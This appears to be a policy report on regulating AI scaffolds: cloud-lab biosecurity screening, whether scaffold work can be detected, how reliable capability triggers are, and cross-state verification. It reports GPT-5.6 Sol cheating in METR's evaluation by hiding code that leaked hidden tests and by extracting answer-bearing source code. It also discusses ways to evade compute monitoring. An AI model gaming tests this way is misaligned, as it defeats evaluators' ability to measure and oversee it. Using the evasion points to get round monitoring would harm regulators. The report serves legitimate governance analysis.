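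AI could also make screening less effective. Most screening looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and a design program might produce a sequence that works like a known one but looks different. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that when an agent sends an order to a cloud laboratory, a separate AI system should predict the structure of the requested molecule before anyone makes it. The proposal fails if the agent can send the order to unregulated equipment elsewhere. NTI wants Congress to authorise tests of screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

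According to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), current biosecurity policy does not address the dangers of combining capable models with laboratories that anyone can use remotely. A customer can design an experiment in one country and have robots carry it out in another. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that these cloud laboratories also create problems for export controls. One likely reason is that the customer receives results rather than equipment.

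*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* reports a proposal for customer checks and an industry group modelled on the one DNA suppliers formed. The forum post on cloud laboratories also proposes that they screen experimental procedures as well as DNA, since a harmless-looking sequence can be part of a dangerous experiment. Screening procedures would be easiest at a laboratory like Ginkgo's, where a program already checks every design before the robots start.

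Even complete DNA screening would leave other routes open. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, one of the experts quoted in the Chinese account, notes that people can modify organisms in many ways without synthesising DNA from scratch. She regards screening as one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help against a pandemic whatever its origin.

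## Whether scaffold development can be detected

A government can inspect laboratories and DNA suppliers because they have addresses, staff and records. Someone writing a scaffold may need only a laptop and an account with a company that rents out a model, so a government that wanted to limit this work would first need a way to detect it.

Most research on checking compliance with AI rules deals with activities much larger than scaffold development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect violations, all concerned with unauthorised training runs or data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has also studied how to verify limits on research. Scaffolds are not its main concern, but many of the methods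 it studied would apply to them.

### What an inspector could see

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written at MIRI. At the paper's assumed speed for an Nvidia H100, about 10^15 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, would occupy about 13,000 H100s for three months. The table compares such a run with a small team building a scaffold around a rented model.

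| What an inspector could look for | Training run of 10^26 FLOP | Building a scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 13,000 H100s | None of the team's own |
| Cost of the chips | About $400 million | None, only a bill for using the model |
| Electricity | About 9 megawatts for the chips alone | That of an ordinary office |
| Site | A data centre with heavy cooling and fast links between chips | Any room |
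| Time | Three months | Days or weeks |
| Staff | A large team with rare skills | One programmer or a few |
| Records elsewhere | Chip sales, power contracts, cloud bills | Requests to a model, mixed with other customers' |

Training can also be hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 could be found, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need about 1,300 H100s for three months, which is close to the 1,000 they are unsure about.

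Much research on training methods is also hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have found about half of them with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher calls that amount "effectively undetectable". Tuning a scaffold on 100 tasks takes about the same amount of compute, by the rough estimate made earlier.

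Many training ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer has to test them at scale before training the model itself. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs on large, monitored clusters. A new method in that code would be evidence of secret research, wherever the research took place. A finished scaffold never has to run on a large cluster, so inspectors have no similar opportunity to detect it.

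### Chip logs and providers' records

A cloud company can often tell what its chips are doing without reading a customer's data. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw, network traffic and processor use. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. It also does worse when a customer spreads a training run over several providers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, warns that chip owners might fool such software with only a small loss in performance. Limiting the speed of the links between chips looks harder to evade, because training needs much faster links than running a finished model does.

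These methods distinguish training a model from running one. Testing a scaffold means running a finished model, so even a perfect classifier would classify it the same way as answering customers' questions.

The company that serves the model has better information because it receives the text. Scher proposes scanning prompts, tool calls and outputs for forbidden research, much as companies already scan for other prohibited uses. He expects adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the scan covers everything would be hard. Scaffold tuning might show up as the same tasks sent repeatedly with different instructions. But any firm that builds a product on a rented model tests it this way before an update, so a rule against this pattern would also flag thousands of ordinary businesses.

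The content of the tasks is a better clue. Someone tuning a scaffold to break into networks has to test it on network attacks, which a provider that scans for cyber misuse may notice. But the provider can see the tasks only if it runs the model. A developer can test a scaffold on an open-weight model using a handful of chips, and the draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Identity checks on cloud customers are also limited, because a customer can split the work among several providers.

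### Staff, interviews and code

People may reveal scaffold development that chip monitoring does not detect. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising for secret projects. Scher suggests a scheme for AI similar to that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

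Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each person who knows about a forbidden project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is about 98 per cent when 200 people know. With three people it is about 6 per cent, and someone working alone has no colleague to report them.

Interviews have the same limit, because inspectors must know whom to interview. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough that a government could keep track of many of them, but almost any competent programmer can write a scaffold.

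For firms that inspectors already know about, Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions sign declarations that no forbidden research is under way. This is cheap, and false statements could carry criminal penalties, as in American financial reporting. He accepts that the declarations would not stop a highly competent adversary.

Inspectors could also have an AI system review all of a firm's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. They would need to know that the system had reviewed everything and that nobody had tricked it. Scaffold improvements can also be harder to recognise than new training algorithms. The most useful addition in Lin and colleagues' automated search was a list of 12 lessons from earlier runs, which a reviewer would have trouble telling from the instructions that any company gives its software.

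Scher also suggests testing AI systems for unexplained gains in performance. If a product became much better at a task while its model stayed the same, the scaffold would be an obvious possible explanation. Scher regards such a gain only as a reason to investigate further. Inspectors could not test a product that its builder kept private.

### Automated search for better scaffolds

An automated search for better scaffolds might be easier to detect than a person writing instructions by hand, because it uses much more computation. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known examples. The search began with a coding agent that had only a command shell and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an earlier agent, favouring high scorers that it had not yet modified much. That agent read the records of its own test runs, then proposed and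 made one change to its own code. The system tested the new version and kept it if it could still edit code. The underlying model stayed the same.

The success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also tested the final scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used. The model solved 59.5 per cent of 200 tasks, compared with 19 per cent in the original scaffold. Part of this gain probably came from adding features that any competent scaffold has, because they deliberately started with a basic agent. The final scaffold performed about as well as the best open-source scaffold they compared it with, but worse than the best commercial ones.

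One run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, incurred "significant API costs", meaning fees for using the model. Each of the 80 agents attempted at most 60 tasks, and the best attempted 140 more. If a dozen agents attempted the extra tasks, the search made about 6,500 attempts. At a million tokens per attempt and the 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token assumed earlier, the search used roughly 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or about two H100s working for two weeks. The token count is a guess, but even ten times as many tokens would need only about 20 H100s over the same period.

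The provider might not notice the search either, because it would look like a busy customer's ordinary use. The same estimate implies about 460 million tokens a day, which is roughly ten times the limit of Anthropic's lowest paid tier but only 3 per cent of the limit of its highest.

Firms may run much larger searches, as Gundlach and colleagues expect, and those would be easier to find. A search a thousand times as large as this one would occupy about 2,000 H100s for two weeks. Any firm with that many chips would probably already be under inspection because of its training runs, and inspectors could also ask it to declare large searches.

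Some newer systems have no separate search to detect because they develop their scaffolds during ordinary use. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while repairing software.

### Copying

Most people who want a good scaffold don't have to develop one. Barbaste and colleagues class seven of the eleven systems they studied as open source, and their paper includes a working 90-line scaffold that anyone can adapt. Zhang and colleagues also published the code for their search. Someone who downloads a finished scaffold skips the trial runs, so a provider that scanned every request for signs of tuning would still find nothing.

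Commercial scaffolds spread too. The code of Anthropic's Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026, and Barbaste and colleagues used a circulating copy in their study. They found that rivals openly copy one another. OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's names for its hooks, the points where users can attach their own programs, and added a feature for importing Claude Code's settings and past sessions. OpenHands can read plugins written for Claude Code.

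How much a leak matters depends on how closely the scaffold fits its model. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a thief needs both if they work well only together. If the scaffold helps any model, one leak can improve many systems. They suggest that companies could make a scaffold depend on outside services that only legitimate organisations can use. Liu and Han found that free scaffolds performed about as well as Claude Code on software repairs, so its leak probably added little to what attackers could already do. A leak could matter much more if the scaffold were built for a dangerous task and had no free equivalent.

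### Restricting the research

One response is to restrict the research itself. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22 and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. An international body would classify restricted work as banned or controlled, and controlled work could continue under monitoring.

They argue that limits on compute cannot last without limits on research. According to an estimate they cite, the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, after three years a single H100 could do training that had taken 16, and inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Better scaffolds create the same difficulty.

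The treaty's list of restricted research includes training methods, chip design and alternatives to machine learning, but not scaffolds. The commentary extends the ban to advances in the algorithms used to run models, which would probably cover some scaffold techniques. However, the treaty permits and encourages work on specific applications that does not advance general ability, so a scaffold that only made a model better at attacking networks might be allowed. The treaty's main purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and a ban meant to prevent misuse would have to define restricted research differently.

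A ban could have some effect even if nobody could verify it. Most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law, and investors would avoid illegal work. Scher's informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that criminalising frontier research would cut effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. A ban would also slow open publication, which spreads much of the knowledge about scaffolds, though people would still have what they had already downloaded.

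These measures would have serious drawbacks. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers and secure workplaces without personal devices. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The rules would cover far more people if they applied to scaffolds. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and many of them write scaffolds for harmless products. In the United States, a ban on publishing code or instructions could conflict with freedom of speech. The government dropped a 1979 case over an article on the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could rule on whether secrecy laws apply to information that private citizens produce.

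### Limiting what inspectors can see

The other response is to accept that governments cannot verify limits on scaffold development and regulate what they can check, such as large training runs, access to the strongest models and the laboratories that carry out experiments. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, favour controls on chips because chips are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms. Their scheme is meant to keep working even if algorithms improve rapidly and developers spread training over many small data centres.

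Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They would need special hardware in data centres and at least one jointly verified facility. Satellite images and intelligence work can show how much another country is building, but reveal little about what its chips compute.

A regulator who cannot see scaffolds being developed must assume that good ones exist, and so needs a wide safety buffer. Allowing for the 20-fold gain at the top of Heim and Koessler's range would lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^23. The lower threshold would cover many more models than the 77 forecast to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, and most of the added models would probably be harmless.

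Controlling access to models can also limit scaffolds without finding the people who write them, because a scaffold can do nothing without a model. Nobody can withdraw open weights after release, so a government taking this approach might have to forbid publishing some capable models. Researchers and small firms would then lose models they can run and study on their own machines.

Scher and colleagues would rather stop earlier, arguing that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more invasive monitoring. Their case for banning research is strongest if a single undetected success could be catastrophic and irreversible. For lesser harms, such as most cyber attacks, the surveillance needed to find scaffold developers would be hard to justify, especially since it would miss most of those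 working alone.

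## How reliably capability triggers can be measured

Governments that cannot watch people build scaffolds can still test the finished systems, and a capability trigger attaches legal duties to the results. A training run's compute total is the same whoever calculates it, but a capability score can change with the scaffold, the budget and the day of the test, even when the model's weights stay the same.

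### What a failed test shows

A system that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, unless it cheated or already knew the answers. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have lacked a tool in its scaffold, run out of budget, or been given too few attempts.

Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot carry out a certain attack. The test detects the ability 60 per cent of the time when the model has it, and gives a false alarm 2 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If the model succeeds on the test, the probability that it has the ability rises to about 97 per cent, but if it fails, the probability falls only to about 29 per cent. The test would have to detect the ability about 95 per cent of the time for a failed attempt to lower the probability below 5 per cent.

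Testers rarely know their detection rate, but it can be low. Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with a lot. Good elicitation also takes skilled people's time. In its original time-horizon study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and gave the others less attention. It treats the resulting horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

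Starace also cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which changing the scaffold made models' scores hard to predict but left their ranking stable. Gundlach and colleagues found rankings much less stable on GAIA. In any case, a capability trigger depends on a system's level of ability, not its rank.

The budget matters in the same way. AISI points out that if a score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which more compute no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. METR observes in a note on capability metrics that no such point exists if the score never levels off. Testers sometimes keep budgets low on purpose, because with large ones the best models solve nearly everything and their scores no longer distinguish them. Low budgets make sense for comparing models, but they are the wrong choice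 for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

A low token budget can also distort forecasts. AISI found that the cyber time horizons of models released over the past year rose about 60 per cent more steeply with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A regulator who extrapolated from the lower-budget tests would expect dangerous models later than they would arrive.

### Whose scaffold counts

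A trigger such as "can break into a defended network" is incomplete unless the rule specifies which scaffolds count. Suppose the trigger is a 60 per cent success rate on a set of simulated attacks. A model scores 45 per cent in its developer's product and 55 per cent in the best scaffold the testers have. A small outside team with a month and $20,000 for computing could build a scaffold that raises the score to 65 per cent. The model triggers the rule only if the rule counts scaffolds that outsiders could build.

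Testing a model in the developer's product is the easiest option to identify and repeat, and it shows what ordinary customers can do. But it leaves out what customers build themselves, and it is of little use for open-weight models, which people run in their own scaffolds. Testing with the testers' best scaffold gives a higher and usually more accurate score, but that score depends on the testers' skill, so two honest laboratories can get different results.

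Counting what outsiders could build comes closest to measuring the actual danger. A stated budget makes this testable, because the regulator can hire a team, give it that much time and money, and see what it produces. Wei and colleagues ran a small version of this test, with eight hours on one processor. The budget should reflect who the rule is meant to stop, since a criminal gang and an intelligence service have very different resources.

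Existing rules partly address this problem. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires tests to match the planned product and realistic attackers. Under its recitals, developers should also consider the software around a model and the compute available to run it, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. Developers therefore decide how good a future scaffold to allow for.

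Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific about the user. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons describes a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities, but does not specify how much of that money might go to a scaffold.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with an agreed scaffold and budget, testers must decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard software tasks, using its simple ReAct scaffold, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in that scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected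 answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a law required stricter safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, a normal working week, Sol would be well below the trigger by METR's standard method. It would be above the trigger if METR excluded the cheating attempts, and far above it if METR counted them as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the standard figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so the scoring choice also changes the ranking.

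How to score a model that passes by reading hidden answers depends on what the trigger is for. If the worry is automated AI research, it is sensible to score the pass as a failure, because the model has not shown that it can do a week of programming. But finding and exploiting a fault in the test environment is some evidence of skill at attacking computers. A separate cyber test would measure that skill better than a time horizon, because the fault might take only minutes to find.

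Leaving out attempts in which the model cheated probably biases the estimate. Models may cheat most on tasks they cannot otherwise solve, in which case leaving out those attempts removes likely failures and raises the estimate. It also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories using the same scoring rule could therefore get different results.

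METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That is a reasonable way for experts to reach a judgement, but a company would have many grounds to contest a legal duty based on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol at High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for self-improvement.

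Ordinary measurements are less erratic but still imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, so the estimate could plausibly be off by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. AISI has estimated that horizons on cyber tasks double every 4.7 months. If software horizons grow at a similar rate, an error that large equals more than five months of progress.

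### When to test again

Scaffolds keep improving after a model is released, so a model that was safely below a trigger can later cross it. A regulator therefore has to decide when to test again.

Suppose the danger threshold is a 40-hour horizon and a model has a 10-hour horizon at release. If better scaffolds double its horizon every eight months, it reaches 40 hours after 16 months. Tests every six months would detect this at month 18, two months late. With worse timing, the delay could be almost six months. A fixed schedule is simple and hard to evade, but it requires the same testing whether or not anything has changed, and the number of old models to retest keeps growing.

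A rule could instead require a new test after a set jump in performance, such as a 10-point rise on a public benchmark when someone runs the same model in a new scaffold. This would focus testing on models whose abilities have changed. But it works only if someone publishes the improvement, and a criminal with a better attack scaffold won't. The benchmark may also not reflect the dangerous ability. For example, Lin and colleagues' improved scaffold added almost nothing on a second set of tasks.

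A safety buffer can allow for improvements that nobody has reported, but it has to cover both the growth between tests and the error in the test itself:

buffer = growth between tests × measurement error

In the example, the horizon grows about 1.7 times in six months. Multiplying this by a measurement error of 2.2 times gives a buffer of about 3.7, so protections should start at a measured horizon of about 11 hours. Even if every test underestimates the horizon by a factor of 2.2, the test at month 12 would show about 13 hours and trigger the protections four months before the model reached the danger line. But a model with a true horizon of 11 hours, about a quarter of the dangerous level, would face the same restrictions. More frequent tests would allow a smaller buffer, but even constant testing would not remove the measurement error.

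Anthropic has used versions of all three approaches. Under an earlier policy, it checked whether, since its last comprehensive assessment, six months had passed or effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown more than fourfold. A critic in the online discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic had promised to make this check only "routinely", and wanted a full assessment at least every six months. Replying to a separate criticism, an Anthropic employee said that testers had significantly under-elicited a model, but that it was far enough from the thresholds for this not to matter. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release when a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

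The version in force since July 2026 relies mainly on a schedule. The risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months must cover every model it has released to the public, including old ones. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A better scaffold for an existing model does not clearly require such an analysis, so it might not be covered until the next report. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

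OpenAI accepts the scaffold problem explicitly. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU, the company says that better scaffolds make results uncertain, so it treats a one-time test as a lower bound. It will decide every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, but it allows itself to skip the update in three cases:

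- The model's capabilities have not materially changed.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code.

The exception for unchanged capabilities is awkward because OpenAI may need to run the very test it would be skipping to find out whether they have changed. The six-month review also covers only OpenAI's most capable models, so an older model that customers still use could drop out of it. The company does promise an update for models covered by EU law if it has reason to believe that a new use or integration in its own systems has materially increased the risk. It says it may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or thinks a model's risks have changed.

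The lighter tests that the EU code requires at preset points do not have to follow its elicitation standard, so a good result is weak evidence that a new scaffold has made no difference, though a bad one can still alert the developer to a problem. Developers must also run a full assessment before putting a model on the market and repeat it in specified circumstances. They must monitor models after release and review their whole safety framework at least once a year.

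### Whether states could check each other's results

International limits on dangerous systems would require governments to trust test results for models developed in other countries. The joint UK and US assessment of Kimi K3, whose results appear earlier, shows how much outside testers can learn on their own. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 July 2026, and CAISI and AISI published their findings a week later, before the weights were public.

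Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench alone. Other models' scores drew on more tasks in more areas, so Kimi K3's score has a wider margin of error. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

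TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights. UK AISI had said that once the weights were released, it would test the model in the same way as other open-weight models. Any government with enough chips can now repeat the tests in any scaffold. Chinese testers could check the ExploitBench part of the assessment because that benchmark is public, but AISI would have to share its simulated company network, The Last Ones, before they could check the rest.

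Two governments could repeat the same test and still get different results. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 0.3 to 45 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent and each government makes ten attempts, there is a 45 per cent chance that one sees at least one success and the other sees none, even if both test honestly in identical scaffolds. A treaty that applied to any model able to complete the attack would therefore have to specify the number of attempts. A hundred attempts with ten successes would narrow the range to about 5 to 18 per cent. They would cost about $8,500 at the $85 that AISI estimates for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6.

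Closed models are much harder for a foreign government to test, because it needs permission from the developer and perhaps from the developer's government. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Foreign testers who relied on ordinary access would have lost it too.

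Evaluators also need more access than an ordinary account gives. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited private reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's scaffold. The EU code requires developers to give independent evaluators resources including past test results, enough time, a compute budget and access to the model's internal signals, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A government might refuse to give a rival's experts this much access, since it could help them copy the model or attack its safeguards.

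The developer can also control what testers publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers of its risk reports more freedom by letting them publish any concern that does not reveal confidential details. States would need a similar rule, with a narrow definition of what counts as confidential.

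Testers also need to keep their tests secret. A realistic test of attacks on power stations or work with pathogens is partly instructions for causing harm, and a developer that sees the tasks can train its next model on them. The EU code addresses some of this. It bars developers from undermining outside tests by storing or analysing their inputs and outputs. Between rival states, a jointly run facility that held both the model and the tests would be safer than a promise, but neither side has built one for this purpose.

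Agreeing on a scaffold would be difficult for a similar reason. A shared basic scaffold would make results easy to repeat but would underestimate the strongest systems, and no government would want to hand over its best scaffold for attacking networks. Instead, each side could use its own scaffold in secret and count any success that the other side could witness. A tester can prove that a system can break into a network by having it do so again, but no similar demonstration can prove that a system is incapable of it. A government that wanted to protect its own industry could also deliberately test its models badly. States would therefore have good reason to believe each other when they report that a system is dangerous, but to doubt each other when they report that it is safe.

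Technical cooperation has begun on a smaller scale. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had met in Seoul to continue work on best practice for evaluations. Shared methods would remove some accidental disagreements, but they would not give one country's testers access to another's models.

### Compute and capability compared

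The table sets the two measures side by side.

| | Training compute | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low: a calculation from model size and data, or from cloud records | High: weeks of skilled work on scaffolds, plus the runs |
| Timing | Before training starts | Once a model exists, and again as scaffolds improve |
| Ease of checking | Good for large runs in known data centres, poor for small or secret ones | Good for a demonstrated success, poor for a reported failure |
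| Typical error | About 30 per cent, the margin the European Commission allows | About 2.2 times either way for a time horizon, and far more if a model cheats |
| Distance from the danger | Large: scaffolds can add the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more compute | Small for what the testers tried, unknown for what they did not |

The rows on error and distance have to be read together. A regulator can know a model's training compute to within 30 per cent and still be wrong about a dangerous ability, because a scaffold added later can have a much larger effect than that margin of error. An error of 2.2 times in a time horizon is much larger, but a time horizon is closer to what the regulator cares about. Running more attempts reduces the part of that error that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from a tool missing in every attempt.

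Capability can be easier to check than compute. A government can test the capabilities of a foreign open-weight model within days of its release, but the developer may never disclose how much compute it used. CAISI and AISI, for example, scored Kimi K3 on ExploitBench without needing to know how much compute Moonshot had used to train it.
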